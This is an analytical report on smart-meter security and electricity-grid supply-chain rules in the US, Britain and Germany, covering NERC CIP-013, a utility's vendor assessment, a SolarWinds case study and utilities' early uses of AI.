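A software bug could do the same without an attacker. The part of the meter that measures electricity leaves the factory sealed, but the company or vendor can update the part that handles communications. That part may also run small programs that calculate the tariff, and one stuck in an endless loop could disable the meter. Anderson pointed out that an internet provider can send technicians to repair 100 routers after a bad update, but nobody can do that quickly for 8 million meters.

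South Africa had already seen a smaller failure of this kind. Customers in Soweto noticed that their prepayment meters went to maximum credit whenever the voltage fell to between 160 and 180 volts. The meters came from a British design, and nobody had tested them for a voltage drop. The utilities discovered the fault when customers started throwing chains over the 11,000-volt lines to lower the voltage. They had to replace 55,000 meters. Anderson and Fuloria estimated that replacing 100 million meters across Europe would cost perhaps $20 billion and take five years.

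Anderson's 2010 paper proposed several ways to limit the damage. A meter could wait 14 days before moving a customer to prepayment, so that people would notice an attack before it took effect. Vendors could build in a backup key and keep its secret half offline in case someone stole the main one. If someone stole a supplier's key, rival suppliers could take over that supplier's meters. The regulator could limit takeovers to a few thousand a day to stop attackers from misusing the arrangement.

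With a limit of 5,000 meters a day, an attacker would need more than two years to seize 4 million. A rival company trying to rescue the same 4 million homes would take just as long, so someone would need the authority to lift the limit in an emergency. An attacker would then have a reason to try to steal that person's key.

The simplest protection is a button that lets customers turn their own power back on, but customers who owe money could press it too. Many prepayment meters have a button that helps with short failures by releasing about 20 kilowatt-hours on credit, enough for two or three days in a typical British home. For power shortages, Anderson preferred to raise the price for a couple of hours instead of using the switch, so that customers could decide what to turn off. Tariffs need protection too, because an attacker could raise the price until a prepayment customer's credit ran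 out.

### American grants and the three-year deadline

The 2009 stimulus law gave the US Department of Energy $3.5 billion for smart-grid projects, many of which included meters. The department awarded all of it to 99 recipients, in grants from $397,000 to $200 million. The government would pay at most half the cost of a project, and recipients had three years to carry it out.

A grant with a deadline makes extra testing expensive. Suppose a utility plans a $100 million project and the government will pay half. Another six months of tests would cost $1 million, but if they made the utility miss the deadline, it could lose up to $50 million in grant money. A vendor that can deliver immediately therefore has an advantage over one that wants to keep testing. The utility can probably add its own half of the cost to its rate base.

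The U.S. Department of Energy required each applicant to describe its approach to security, and the department's reviewers found that 36 of the 99 approaches lacked at least one required element. The department then told recipients to write full security plans. Its auditors read five of these plans and found three incomplete, according to the Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Management of the Smart Grid Investment Grant Program* (2012).

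One weak plan described how the recipient assessed and reduced its risks, but the recipient told the auditors it had never done a formal risk assessment. Another mentioned monitoring and alarms without explaining how they would work on the recipient's own system. Officials knew about many of these weaknesses and approved the plans anyway. They also gave recipients the full three years to put the security controls in place, so equipment could be running long before its protection was ready.

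The auditors attributed much of this to haste. The department had hired many new staff and borrowed others to distribute the money. Only two of its ten project officers had the required training and certification, and one of those two could oversee only grants under $10 million. Five of the ten were responsible for grants of $100 million to $200 million.

Officials replied that the government normally has a limited role in managing a grant, and that asking for security plans at all was an extra precaution. They also promised yearly site visits with expert reviews of each recipient's security. That is a reasonable defence of a grant programme, but it does not establish who was supposed to check the meters. The CIP standards did not cover local distribution, so checking them fell to the utilities and, to some extent, their state commissions.

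The audit is weak evidence about the equipment because it covered only five plans, and the auditors judged documents rather than testing meters. The quality of a utility's plan may not reflect how carefully it bought equipment or whether it carried the plan out.

### Tests of American meters

Security firms tested the meters and found them less secure than the paperwork suggested. In 2009 Mike Davis of IOActive showed that a worm could spread from meter to meter over their radio network. In a simulation of 22,000 homes, it took over about 15,000 meters within a day. In March 2010 Joshua Wright of InGuardians, a firm that three utilities had hired to test their meters, described more flaws to the Associated Press. According to Pickens's summary of the report, *Security Holes Found In "Smart" Meters*, an attacker could steal a meter from outside a house and reprogram it, then change other people's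 bills or switch their power on and off. The attacker might also get from the meter into the utility's network.

Neither firm named the vendors whose meters had failed. Utilities that paid for tests could demand repairs, but other utilities could not use the results to choose a safer product. The same was true of Idaho National Laboratory's assessments of control systems.

The United States had more than 8 million smart meters by the time of the Associated Press report. Three months later, Security Magazine's *Smart Grid Security* (2010) reported that utilities were still installing thousands a day in the rush for stimulus money, while experts warned that the meters were easy to hack. By 2022, American utilities had about 119 million smart meters, roughly 72% of the country's electric meters.

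The industry's more constructive response was to write requirements. The Department of Energy's procurement language for smart-meter networks came out in 2009, and NIST, the federal standards agency, published security guidelines in 2010. More than 300 engineers and others took part in open work on American smart-grid standards. But utilities did not have to follow NIST's guidelines, and many had already chosen their vendors.

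Vendors could repair some flaws with a remote update, an advantage over the Soweto meters, but the update channel is also one of the most attractive targets for an attacker. A utility that buys an updatable product before it is secure depends on the vendor to secure it later, after the utility has lost most of its bargaining power.

The best-known American attack on smart meters was aimed at stealing power. In 2009 a utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate widespread power theft that it linked to its smart meters. Schneier's *Smart Meter Hacks* quotes the journalist Brian Krebs, who reported that the FBI suspected former employees and believed people with moderate computer skills could compromise the meters using cheap tools. Utilities lose money directly from theft, so they have a stronger reason to prevent it than to protect customers from a rare mass disconnection.

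### Britain's central communications company

British households can change energy supplier without changing their meter, so every supplier must be able to work with every other supplier's meters. To make this easier, the government gave a licensed monopoly, the Data Communications Company (DCC), the job of carrying messages between suppliers and meters. The government intended this arrangement to reduce lock-in and help suppliers compete.

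Britain's central design also put a great deal of control in one place. In *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters* (2010), Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett told the regulator that such a design would be much more exposed to an attack on the off switch than a distributed one. The government had published only four pages of security proposals and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The three contrasted this with the open American process. They expected outsiders to find flaws sooner or later, and preferred that this happen before the meters were installed.

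In 2010 Britain had six large energy suppliers and three main makers of electricity meters, which gave eighteen combinations of meter and supplier software. Anderson thought this variety might limit how far an error or attack could spread. But eighteen combinations need more testing than one, and a small new supplier would have struggled to support them all.

Britain's final system included some of the protections critics had wanted. To cut off a home, a supplier signs the command and DCC adds its own authentication code. The meter checks both, so an attacker who breaks into DCC alone cannot cut off homes across the country. DCC also holds back a supplier's commands if their number exceeds a preset limit, much like the proposed cap on takeovers.

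Britain added product certification for the second generation of meters. GCHQ, the government's electronic intelligence agency, set the security requirements, and an approved laboratory tests each product against them. Suppliers can use a vendor's meters and communications hubs on the DCC network only if the products have a Commercial Product Assurance certificate. Unlike Shell's Achilles requirement, this rule applies to every buyer in the market, so a supplier can't save money by accepting an uncertified product.

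The government had wanted DCC's system ready by September 2014, about eighteen months after work began, but it did not go live until November 2016. In the meantime, suppliers met their installation targets with first-generation meters.

### First-generation meters and changes of supplier

The supplier that installed a first-generation meter also arranged its communications. If the customer switched to a supplier that had no connection to that system, the meter kept measuring energy but stopped sending readings, so the household had to read it by hand. The term for this in official statistics is "traditional mode".

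Customers who wanted to keep their smart functions had a reason not to switch suppliers, so a programme intended to help competition locked some people in. Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett had warned in 2010 that a few million meters might be in homes before the security specification was final. They doubted that the government would then be willing to make suppliers replace those meters.

The government had DCC connect the first-generation meters to its network remotely instead of replacing them at once. Once a meter is connected, any supplier can communicate with it. It is unclear how much of the programme's cost came from this migration, and many of the meters will need replacing soon anyway. At the end of 2025, Britain still had 13 million first-generation meters and 27 million second-generation ones, according to *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026).

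The next problem is that the 2G and 3G mobile networks will all be closed by 2033. Second-generation meters that depend on them need only a new communications hub. First-generation meters have the hub built in, so suppliers must replace the whole meter, according to Octopus Energy's *Smart meter replacements*. A separate hub in the first meters would have made the problem much cheaper to fix.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The government put it at about £2 per household, which ISPreview's *7 million UK smart meters at risk of connectivity loss* (2023) considered unrealistically low. Across roughly 28 million households, that is £56 million, or £8 for each of the 7 million meters then at risk. This looks too low, since it is hard to see how a supplier could send someone to a home for £8. TechRadar's *Millions of UK smart meters will need replacing* gave a possible cost of £4 billion,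 which would be over £570 per meter if it covered the same 7 million. That is probably too high, unless the estimate includes many more meters.

Installers in Britain already spend much of their time replacing smart meters. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) reports that large suppliers fitted roughly 1.07 million smart meters in homes between April and June 2026, and that 53% of these replaced another smart meter, up from 14% in early 2022. Britain originally aimed to finish its rollout in 2019. At the end of June 2026, it had 42 million smart and advanced meters, 72% of all its meters.

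About 3.1 million smart meters (8%) were still working in traditional mode. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had counted about 3 million (9%) that were not working properly in March 2023, so the share has barely changed. The causes have changed somewhat, since DCC has connected many older meters, but losing contact with a new meter has the same result for the customer. Citizens Advice (2026) reports that smart-meter problems have been the most common reason for complaints to energy suppliers so far this year.

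The targets probably contributed to this. Suppliers got credit for installing a meter, but their duty to keep it working required only "all reasonable steps". pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026) reports that installation and replacement milestones become binding "without tolerances" from January 2027. The *Smart metering policy framework post 2025 impact assessment* adds a 90-day period for suppliers to get a faulty meter communicating again, although the duty still refers to reasonable steps.

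### German gateways and the first certificate

Germany put most of the security in a separate device called a gateway, which handles all communication between the meter and the outside world. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) set out the requirements for gateways in a protection profile, the document laboratories use to evaluate a type of product under the Common Criteria. The gateway needs a hardware security module to protect the keys that sign meter readings, and every software upgrade has to go through a strict evaluation.

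In 2011, years before any gateway had passed, Anderson and Fuloria warned that such a device might be too expensive to install widely. They also thought strict control of upgrades would prevent other companies from adding services, such as a program that starts the washing machine when electricity is cheap. They suggested having the meter sign its own readings and send them through a simple gateway that nobody needed to trust. If the gateway failed, the customer could switch it off until the vendor repaired it.

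The Cambridge design protects the bill more fully than it protects the power supply. A hacked gateway couldn't change a signed reading, but it could still turn off thousands of heat pumps until their owners noticed. BSI's design is meant to prevent the break-in, while the Cambridge design relies on households to limit the harm by flipping a switch, which works only if someone is at home and knows which one.

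BSI awarded the first gateway certificate in December 2018, to Power Plus Communications (PPC) and its software partner OpenLimit. By law, mandatory installation could not start until at least three independent vendors had certified products, so that meter operators would not all have to buy from one company. Sagemcom Dr. Neuhaus and EMH Metering qualified in 2019, and Theben later became the fourth vendor.

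Few of the certification schemes for control products included anything like the three-vendor rule. Without that rule, PPC could have charged almost any price to operators with a legal duty to buy. But the rule also made everyone wait for the third vendor, however good the first gateway was, and operators lost about a year between the first and third certificates.

BSI declared in early 2020 that the mandatory rollout could begin. Operators then had to install certified systems where installation was mandatory and could no longer choose most alternatives.

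### The Münster ruling and the 2023 law

On March 4, 2021, the Higher Administrative Court in Münster suspended BSI's declaration in an interim ruling. A company that sold other metering systems had brought the case. The court found that the declaration was probably unlawful because the certified gateways did not meet all the legal requirements for working with other equipment. BSI had in effect certified them against a shorter list of functions. The court reasoned that only the legislature could lower the statutory minimum if vendors could not yet meet it.

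The gateways had passed a demanding security evaluation but failed to meet the law because the certificate and the law covered different things, much as an Achilles certificate covered network traffic but not authentication. Nobody had shown that the gateways were insecure. The case also gave a competitor a legitimate way to challenge a certification that had shut it out of the market, but it created uncertainty for every operator that had already ordered gateways.

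Parliament changed the Metering Act that summer to protect the meters already installed and let vendors add functions in stages. BSI withdrew its declaration in 2022. A new law in May 2023 replaced the declaration and the three-vendor condition with fixed dates. Operators could start installing certified gateways that lacked some functions and receive the rest through later updates.

This change moved Germany closer to the American approach. Gateways must still be certified before installation, but they no longer need to have every function at that point. This lets operators install them sooner, though operators now bear more of the risk that a vendor delivers the missing functions late.

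Under the new timetable, operators had to install smart meters in at least 20% of the required cases by the end of 2025 and must reach 90% by the end of 2032. These cases include households that use at least 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year and those with equipment the grid operator can control, such as a heat pump or car charger. In March 2026, the German energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, opened proceedings against 77 companies that had apparently not installed a single smart meter (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). heise online's *Smart meter rollout* (2026) reported that 488 of 813 operators had missed the 20% target, or 434 operators if voluntarily fitted meters are counted.

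By the end of June 2026, 5.9% of Germany's 54 million metering points had a smart meter, after operators added 765,000 in six months. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Smart Meter* compared this with about 66% of household customers across the EU and Norway at the end of 2025. Germany had the lowest share of the countries compared. The gap somewhat overstates Germany's delay, because the law doesn't require a smart meter in most homes.

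The share of mandatory installations completed is a fairer measure of progress. *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (Jendrischik, 2026) reported that operators had completed 26.1% of them by June 2026, and that 41 operators had yet to complete any. To reach 90% on time, operators need to add nearly ten percentage points a year. That is more than they managed in the first years after the 2023 law, although the biggest operators show that faster progress is possible.

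Westnetz and Stromnetz Berlin had each reached 60%, while Netze BW stood at 24%. All of them can buy from the same certified vendors, so certification can't explain the differences. Size seems to matter more. Operators with fewer than 30,000 metering points were on average about ten percentage points behind those with over 500,000. People in the industry say the business becomes profitable only above 500,000 metering points, and only 19 operators are that big.

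Some local results also look more impressive than they are, because the regulator now counts voluntarily ordered meters towards the mandatory share. This change raised Flensburg's figure from 21% to 79%.

Operators blame legal and technical requirements, which cause them great difficulty, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Smart Meter in Deutschland* (2026). One campaign group wants small operators to merge and proposes a simpler "Smart Meter Light". A simpler device might well speed up installation, but the savings would depend on which protections it left out. A device that only measured electricity would need less protection than one that could also control a heat pump.

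### Speed, cost and vendors compared

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Installation first, with security plans alongside | First-generation meters, then a central network and certified products | Certified gateways before mandatory installation |
| Share of meters | About 72% of electric meters in 2022 | 72% of electricity and gas meters in June 2026 | 5.9% of metering points in June 2026 |
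| Public cost figure | $3.5 billion in grants, at most half of each project | £13.5 billion for 2013–2034, in 2011 prices | Costs spread over more than 800 operators |
| Vendors | Several large makers, with each utility usually choosing one or two | Three main electricity-meter makers in 2010 | Four makers of certified gateways |
| Main lock-in | The utility depends on the maker of its radio network | Early meters depended on the first supplier's system, and all now depend on DCC | Operators depend on a small group of certified vendors |
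| Known problems | Power theft and flaws found in tests | Millions of meters not communicating | Delay, and missing functions |

The cost figures differ too much in scope to identify the cheapest approach. The American grants paid for other grid equipment as well as meters, and utilities paid at least half the cost. Britain's £13.5 billion, a 2019 government estimate cited by a UK Parliament committee, covers two decades and both electricity and gas, and comes to about £235 for each of the country's 57.5 million meters. Customers pay most of it through their bills. The same estimate put the benefits at £19.5 billion.

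Germany avoided Britain's mistake of installing millions of meters that worked with only some suppliers, but as a result, most German households spent a decade unable to use tariffs that follow the price of electricity. Britain got its meters sooner but is replacing many of them early. Neither government could have known the full consequences in advance, though critics in both countries had identified the main risk before mass installation began.

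The timing of buyers' common requirements mattered more than the number of vendors. Several makers competed in the United States, but testers still found serious flaws in their products. British suppliers competed for customers while using meters that rivals could not always read. In both countries, buyers rewarded vendors for fast delivery, and common security rules came only after many orders had been placed. Germany set its rules first, but vendors had to meet a specification that few buyers elsewhere would pay for.

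It is much harder to say which country is safest from an attack on its meters. A country may have few recorded attacks because its meters are well protected, because attackers have little interest in them, or because attacks are poorly reported, and the public evidence does not show which. Someone who alters a meter to steal electricity gains immediately, but a mass disconnection would mostly attract a hostile state, a terrorist or a blackmailer, so years without one may mean only that nobody has tried.

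Even warnings about theft can be slow to reach utilities. The FBI sent its alert about Puerto Rico to selected people in industry and law enforcement in May 2010, and Krebs made it public in April 2012. A utility buying meters in those two years could easily have missed the alert.

Germany's record is especially hard to interpret because its certified system has not yet been used for much that would make it a valuable target. According to VKU (2026), the association of municipal utilities, operators cannot yet use the system to control solar panels, heat pumps and other equipment on a large scale, and a robust version is unlikely before 2028.

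## Supply-chain rules since 2016: reaching the vendor through the utility

In July 2016 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on how utilities buy the computers that run the grid. Two years earlier, attackers had put infected installation files on the websites of several control-system suppliers, and customers downloaded them thinking they were genuine. FERC had no authority over suppliers, so it could only make utilities take more care in choosing and supervising them.

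In Order No. 912, FERC (2025) listed four aims of the 2016 order. Utilities should be able to tell genuine software from altered copies, control vendors' remote connections, and consider security when they plan new systems. They should also avoid vendors that pose significant risks and products that fail minimum security criteria.

NERC responded with CIP-013, which took effect on October 1, 2020, more than four years after FERC's order. A utility has to write a plan for managing supply-chain risks (requirement R1), follow it in each relevant purchase (R2) and have a senior manager approve it at least every 15 months (R3). The standard covers only high- and medium-impact control systems, so a utility can buy a low-impact system without meeting these requirements.

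### The six matters in R1.2

Under R1.1, the utility must assess the risks of buying and installing a product or changing vendors. R1.2 requires its purchasing process to address six matters where they apply. *Supply Chain* (Barber, 2026), a presentation for the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, lists them. The examples here are invented.

| Part | Matter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1.2.1 | The vendor reports incidents that put the utility at risk | Thieves copy a relay maker's customer passwords, and the maker warns the utility |
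| R1.2.2 | Vendor and utility coordinate their response | The maker identifies the affected relays, and the utility disconnects them from the network until it has new passwords |
| R1.2.3 | The vendor reports when its staff should lose access | A technician leaves the maker, and the utility cancels the technician's substation badge |
| R1.2.4 | The vendor discloses known flaws | The maker finds that a certain message crashes its relay and tells customers |
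| R1.2.5 | The utility can verify that software is genuine and unaltered | An engineer compares an update's digital fingerprint with the one the maker published |
| R1.2.6 | Both sides coordinate controls on remote access | The maker's engineer can connect only when the utility opens the line, and an operator can cut it |

The six items in R1.2 all deal with communication, delivery or access, and none requires a controller to check who sent a command. A utility ought to notice that a controller lacks this check when it assesses the product under R1.1, but the standard lets the utility decide what to do about it. R1.2 also sets no deadlines for the vendor's reports.

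### Contract terms and vendor performance

A note to R2 limits the standard further by excluding "the actual terms and conditions of a procurement contract" and "vendor performance and adherence to a contract" from the requirement, as quoted by Alrich (2018), a consultant on the CIP standards. FERC reaffirmed in 2025 that utilities don't have to renegotiate existing contracts either.

An auditor therefore can't penalise a utility just because its contract lacks a clause on incident reports, or because the vendor broke such a clause. The auditor can check whether the utility followed its own plan. This is fair to a utility that asked for a term and didn't get it. But it also means that each utility writes the plan it is audited against, and can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. Utilities once had similar freedom under CIP-002, when each chose its own method for finding critical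 assets.

Alrich thought it was a big mistake for utilities to rely mainly on contract language to comply. A clause reduces risk only if the vendor does what it agreed to, and the utility has to check that itself.

### One purchase, from questionnaire to contract

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power (LADWP), a city-owned utility, normally requires a relay maker to get onto a list of approved vendors before it can bid to supply protective relays for a medium-impact substation (*Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan*, 2024). To qualify, the relay maker can submit a certificate under a standard such as IEC 62443 or ISO 27001, complete LADWP's 99-item questionnaire, or submit answers to an industry-wide questionnaire, which saves vendors from answering different questions for every customer.

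A committee from the purchasing, cybersecurity and compliance offices scores the answers. Descriptive answers earn between zero and three points, and a yes to a yes-or-no question usually earns five. The committee averages its members' scores, and a vendor needs 70% to pass.

An answer that "adequately meets standard industry practices" earns two points out of three, or 67%, so a vendor with only adequate descriptions needs some of the yes-or-no points to pass. The yes-or-no questions also carry a lot of weight. Answering yes to whether the vendor checks its developers' backgrounds appears to earn five points, while an outstanding description of how it secures software development earns three. A vendor could score zero on all five items about software development and still pass. Committee members can adjust a score after they read the vendor's comments, which may correct some of this.

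The questionnaire also misnumbers its question about disclosing flaws as R1.2.3, which is the number for staff access. It has no question about whether the vendor will tell LADWP when one of the vendor's staff should lose access, although it does have one about how soon the vendor itself removes access for employees it dismisses.

LADWP sends its call for bids only to vendors on the list, and its normal purchasing rules apply from then on. The list can keep out a cheap bidder with poor security, which protects more careful vendors from being undercut. But as far as the plan shows, a vendor that scored 71% competes on the same terms as one that scored 95%, so vendors have little reason to do more than pass.

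The plan calls for the R1.2 matters to go into the contract but doesn't print the wording. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents shareholder-owned electric companies, publishes clauses that a utility can adapt. Under EEI's *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the relay maker would have to:

- report a security incident immediately after it knows of one or reasonably believes one has happened
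- let the utility inspect its response plan, with trade secrets blacked out
- review every quarter which of its staff still need access to the utility's systems
- confirm in writing that it has permanently closed any backdoors it created
- publish a digital fingerprint for each update
- give each of its engineers a separate account for remote work

The model contract language leaves several deadlines blank for the two sides to fill in. Suppose the maker discovers a serious flaw in its relay on March 1. It would have 30 days, until March 31, to describe the flaw to the utility. For the repair, the model language suggests 7, 14 or 21 days, the same figures as the 2014 contract language for the energy sector. If the two sides chose 21 days, the repair would be due on March 22, nine days before the maker had to explain the flaw.

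The clause on third-party software inside the product gives the vendor 30 days to pass on an ordinary repair after the original supplier releases it. Critical repairs are supposed to arrive sooner, but the suggested periods for them are 30, 60 or 90 days. A utility that copied those figures would give the vendor at least as long for a critical repair as for an ordinary one.

According to Barber, CIP-007 gives a utility 35 days after evaluating a security patch to install it or write a dated plan for managing the flaw in the meantime. The utility cannot negotiate that deadline, but the vendor's deadline for supplying the patch depends on what the utility could get into the contract.

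### When the vendor refuses

According to NERC's technical rationale for the standard, which EEI quotes, getting a particular term "may not be feasible," and not getting it does not count as a failure to carry out the plan. If the relay maker won't promise to report incidents, the utility still has to deal with the risk.

NERC's *Vendor Risk Management Lifecycle*, a voluntary guideline from 2019, suggests that as a fallback the utility can ask for a letter from a senior executive at the vendor. If the vendor will only commit verbally, the utility can record the conversation with permission or take careful notes. If the vendor later breaks its commitment, the utility can complain to the vendor's management, mark the vendor down in future tenders, take legal action or consider ending the relationship. If the vendor won't cooperate, the utility has to reduce the risk itself wherever its own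 plan requires it.

LADWP has a substitute for each of the six matters. For example, it relies on its own account controls if a vendor doesn't report departing staff, and on its own vulnerability assessments if a vendor doesn't disclose flaws.

Some of these substitutes work much better than others. A utility can cut off a vendor's remote connection without the vendor's help, and CIP-005 requires it to have a way to do so. But the utility's own assessments may miss a flaw that only the vendor knows about, and it can't respond to a break-in at the vendor's offices until someone tells it. The vendor's cooperation therefore matters most for incident reports and disclosure of flaws.

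LADWP can also make an exception for a vendor that fails the assessment, or for a critical vendor that can't or won't fill in the questionnaire. A senior manager has to approve the exception, and LADWP has to write a plan to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The plan specifically mentions vendors of highly specialised or proprietary products. Utilities often can't easily replace these vendors, so the firms with the most bargaining power are also the most likely to get an exception.

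When a utility buys through a reseller, the contract may not bind the manufacturer. LADWP deals with this by having an approved manufacturer ship the equipment directly, even when an unapproved reseller makes the sale. This reduces the chance of tampering in transit but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to report flaws.

### Certificates and flexible terms

A utility could try to avoid most of these negotiations by buying only certified products. NERC recommended in 2019 that utilities consider certificates, but warned that making one an absolute requirement "may lead to cost increases or refusal by the vendor to sell". It advised utilities to ask for supporting evidence, such as an audit report, and to make the vendor answer any question the certificate doesn't cover.

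LADWP follows part of this advice, since it accepts a certificate but doesn't require one. However, a certificate can replace the whole questionnaire, and an ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages its own information security rather than its products.

NERC's December 2025 guideline, *Supply Chain Procurement Language*, also favours flexibility. It advises utilities to set some minimum terms but adapt the rest to the vendor and the risk, since rigid terms can delay purchases they need. Small vendors may protect their systems differently from the large companies most of these programmes were designed for. Existing vendors may not accept new terms until their contracts are due for renewal, so utilities should plan for that date. The guideline also recommends reviewing terms regularly as technology changes, including for cloud services and AI.

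NERC wants utilities to buy under contract where they can. If a utility buys a replacement part on a credit card in an emergency, it should document the exception afterwards and deal with any risks the purchase created.

EEI's model calls for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, but the guideline is more cautious about these lists. A utility that hears about a flaw in a shared component can use them to check which of its products contain it. That would have helped with ProConOS, the program that turned up in controllers from at least a dozen manufacturers. But NERC notes that most vendors still struggle to produce credible lists in a standard form, so a utility that demands one may get an unreliable one.

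NERC's advice makes sense for a buyer that needs the equipment and has few alternatives, but it weakens the pressure a common set of terms could put on vendors. The guideline's only specific measure of success is how many utilities have used one of its listed resources, which wouldn't show whether vendors accepted tougher terms or sold safer products.

### Order No. 912 and the next version

NERC has extended CIP-013 to more kinds of equipment over time.

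| Version | FERC approval | In force | Equipment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-013-1 | October 2018 | October 2020 | High- and medium-impact control systems |
| CIP-013-2 | March 2021 | October 2022 | Systems that control or monitor access to them, such as firewalls |
| CIP-013-3 | March 2026 | July 2028 | Shared hardware that runs several virtual computers |
| CIP-013-4 | Draft | At least 18 months after approval | Other devices on the same protected network |

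FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards, which appear to include CIP-013-3. Utilities may adopt them before the 2028 deadline, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026).

CIP-013-4 is NERC's response to Order No. 912 of September 2025, in which FERC found that the plans CIP-013 requires were not enough to protect the grid. A utility could assess a relay, store it as a spare and install it five years later without looking at the risks again. It also did not have to reassess a vendor during a long contract, even if another company had bought that vendor. The standards did not require consistent, timely and documented responses to the risks a utility found. They also gave little protection to ancillary devices that share a network with a control system, though an attacker might reach the control system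 through them.

FERC had proposed going further by requiring utilities to check that the information vendors gave them was complete and accurate, but it dropped the proposal after a workshop in March 2025. Nobody disputed that relying on a vendor's answers alone was risky, but utilities and other participants said they lacked leverage over vendors, checking would cost too much, and it was unclear what evidence would satisfy an auditor. Amazon Web Services, itself a vendor, supported the proposal and suggested using third-party certificates. Public power utilities preferred a single set of vendor security protocols approved by NERC or the government.

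These objections are a problem for the whole approach because FERC can reach vendors only through utilities, and the utilities say they can't make vendors prove their answers. FERC encouraged utilities to check the answers voluntarily and asked NERC to consider a central place for sharing information about vendors. This would spare hundreds of utilities from sending the same questions, but they could all then rely on the same wrong answer.

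Johnson (2026), in *2025-06 Project Update*, described the draft of CIP-013-4 as it stood on April 30, 2026. A utility would have to reassess a product before putting it into service if the last assessment was more than 24 months old for a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. After that, it would have to reassess vendors and products periodically, and document, track and respond to the risks it found.

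Utilities would choose the interval for those later reviews. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) explains that FERC ordered a maximum period only before installation. The reviews would cover products that utilities bought before CIP-013 existed, including some that their makers no longer support. That closes a gap, because much of the grid's equipment is older than the standard. But if a review finds a serious risk in an existing contract, the utility only has to respond as its own plan provides, and at minimum document and track the risk.

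One assessment can cover every copy of a product. NERC's example is ten relays with the same hardware and internal software. The example doesn't show how much that software can change before the utility needs a new assessment, which is the harder question for products that vendors update often.

NERC planned the first ballot for May 26 to July 9, 2026, and has until May 2027 to submit the standard. If FERC took six months to approve it, the new rules would start in July 2029, nearly four years after Order No. 912.

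The US government has begun to restrict some products by origin, which FERC declined to do in Order No. 912. According to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*, an executive order of August 26, 2026 declared a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid. The order also covers software and vendors' remote access, and it does not exempt equipment already in service. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* reports that in September the Energy Department was still asking how to treat that equipment and how to define "foreign-produced". A ban can keep a product off the grid even if its vendor answers every questionnaire well, but country of origin is a poor guide to how well a vendor protects its software.

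### Testing the rules against SolarWinds

The American company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor. SolarWinds unknowingly sent out the backdoor in updates between March and June 2020, and up to about 18,000 customers installed them. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December.

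CIP-013 took effect in October 2020, after those updates had gone out, and at first it covered only the control systems themselves. A utility might have run Orion on its office network, which CIP-013 still doesn't cover, or on a type of ancillary device that only the draft fourth version would cover.

If the current rules had applied to a utility's copy of Orion, CIP-010 would have required the utility to verify who supplied an update and that nobody had altered it, if the supplier provided a way to do so. To make alterations detectable, the vendor calculates a hash, a long number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The utility recalculates the hash after downloading the update and compares the two. Vendors can also sign the file digitally, which shows that it came from them.

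These checks can catch a fake update from an imitation website or a file altered in transit. They would not have caught the Orion backdoor, because the attackers inserted it before SolarWinds signed the update. The infected file came from SolarWinds, and its hash matched.

A questionnaire would probably have missed it too. LADWP rightly asks who can access a vendor's code and how the vendor tracks changes, but SolarWinds didn't know about the intruders, so it could have answered honestly and still given a false impression. The checks that FERC dropped might have confirmed only that SolarWinds had written procedures. A list of Orion's components would not have helped much either, since the attackers hid their code inside one of SolarWinds' own components.

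The terms on reporting incidents and coordinating a response would have been more useful once the backdoor was discovered, because a utility needed to know quickly which versions were infected and what to disconnect. EEI's clause requires the vendor to give notice as soon as it knows or reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but SolarWinds did not learn of the backdoor until about nine months after the first infected update.

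An older rule, CIP-005, might have limited the damage in the meantime. It requires utilities to block outgoing connections from their protected networks unless they have a reason to allow them. The backdoor had to contact the attackers' server over the internet before they could use it, so a utility that followed the rule properly could have kept the attackers out without any help from SolarWinds.

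## AI products for utilities and how their sellers compete

In late 2026, utilities use AI mostly where a mistake does little harm, such as answering a customer's question about a bill, or where a person can catch it. A wrong command to a circuit breaker can cut off power to a town before anyone notices. Vendors sell AI for both low-risk and high-risk work, and their announcements often make it hard to tell whether a utility uses a tool daily or is still testing it.

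### From customer service to closed-loop control

Customer service is the safest place for a utility to start using AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that a chatbot at the British supplier Octopus Energy handles 44% of customer enquiries and does the work of about 250 people. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The figures come from a software company's product page, so they may be flattering. Utilities also use AI to draft messages about power cuts, where a mistake matters more because people plan around when they expect the power back.

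Some utilities use AI for inspection. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Con Edison in New York uses it to find equipment problems early, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to look for overgrown vegetation in drone images. Austin Energy in Texas announced in August 2024 that it had fully deployed an AI wildfire-detection system. A false alarm wastes a crew's time, but a missed branch can contribute to a costly blackout, as overgrown trees did in 2003.

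Forecasting errors affect the whole system at once. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, built its own two forecasting tools and was using them by August 2025. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the tools average the results of seven models and use a separate model for some extreme weather.

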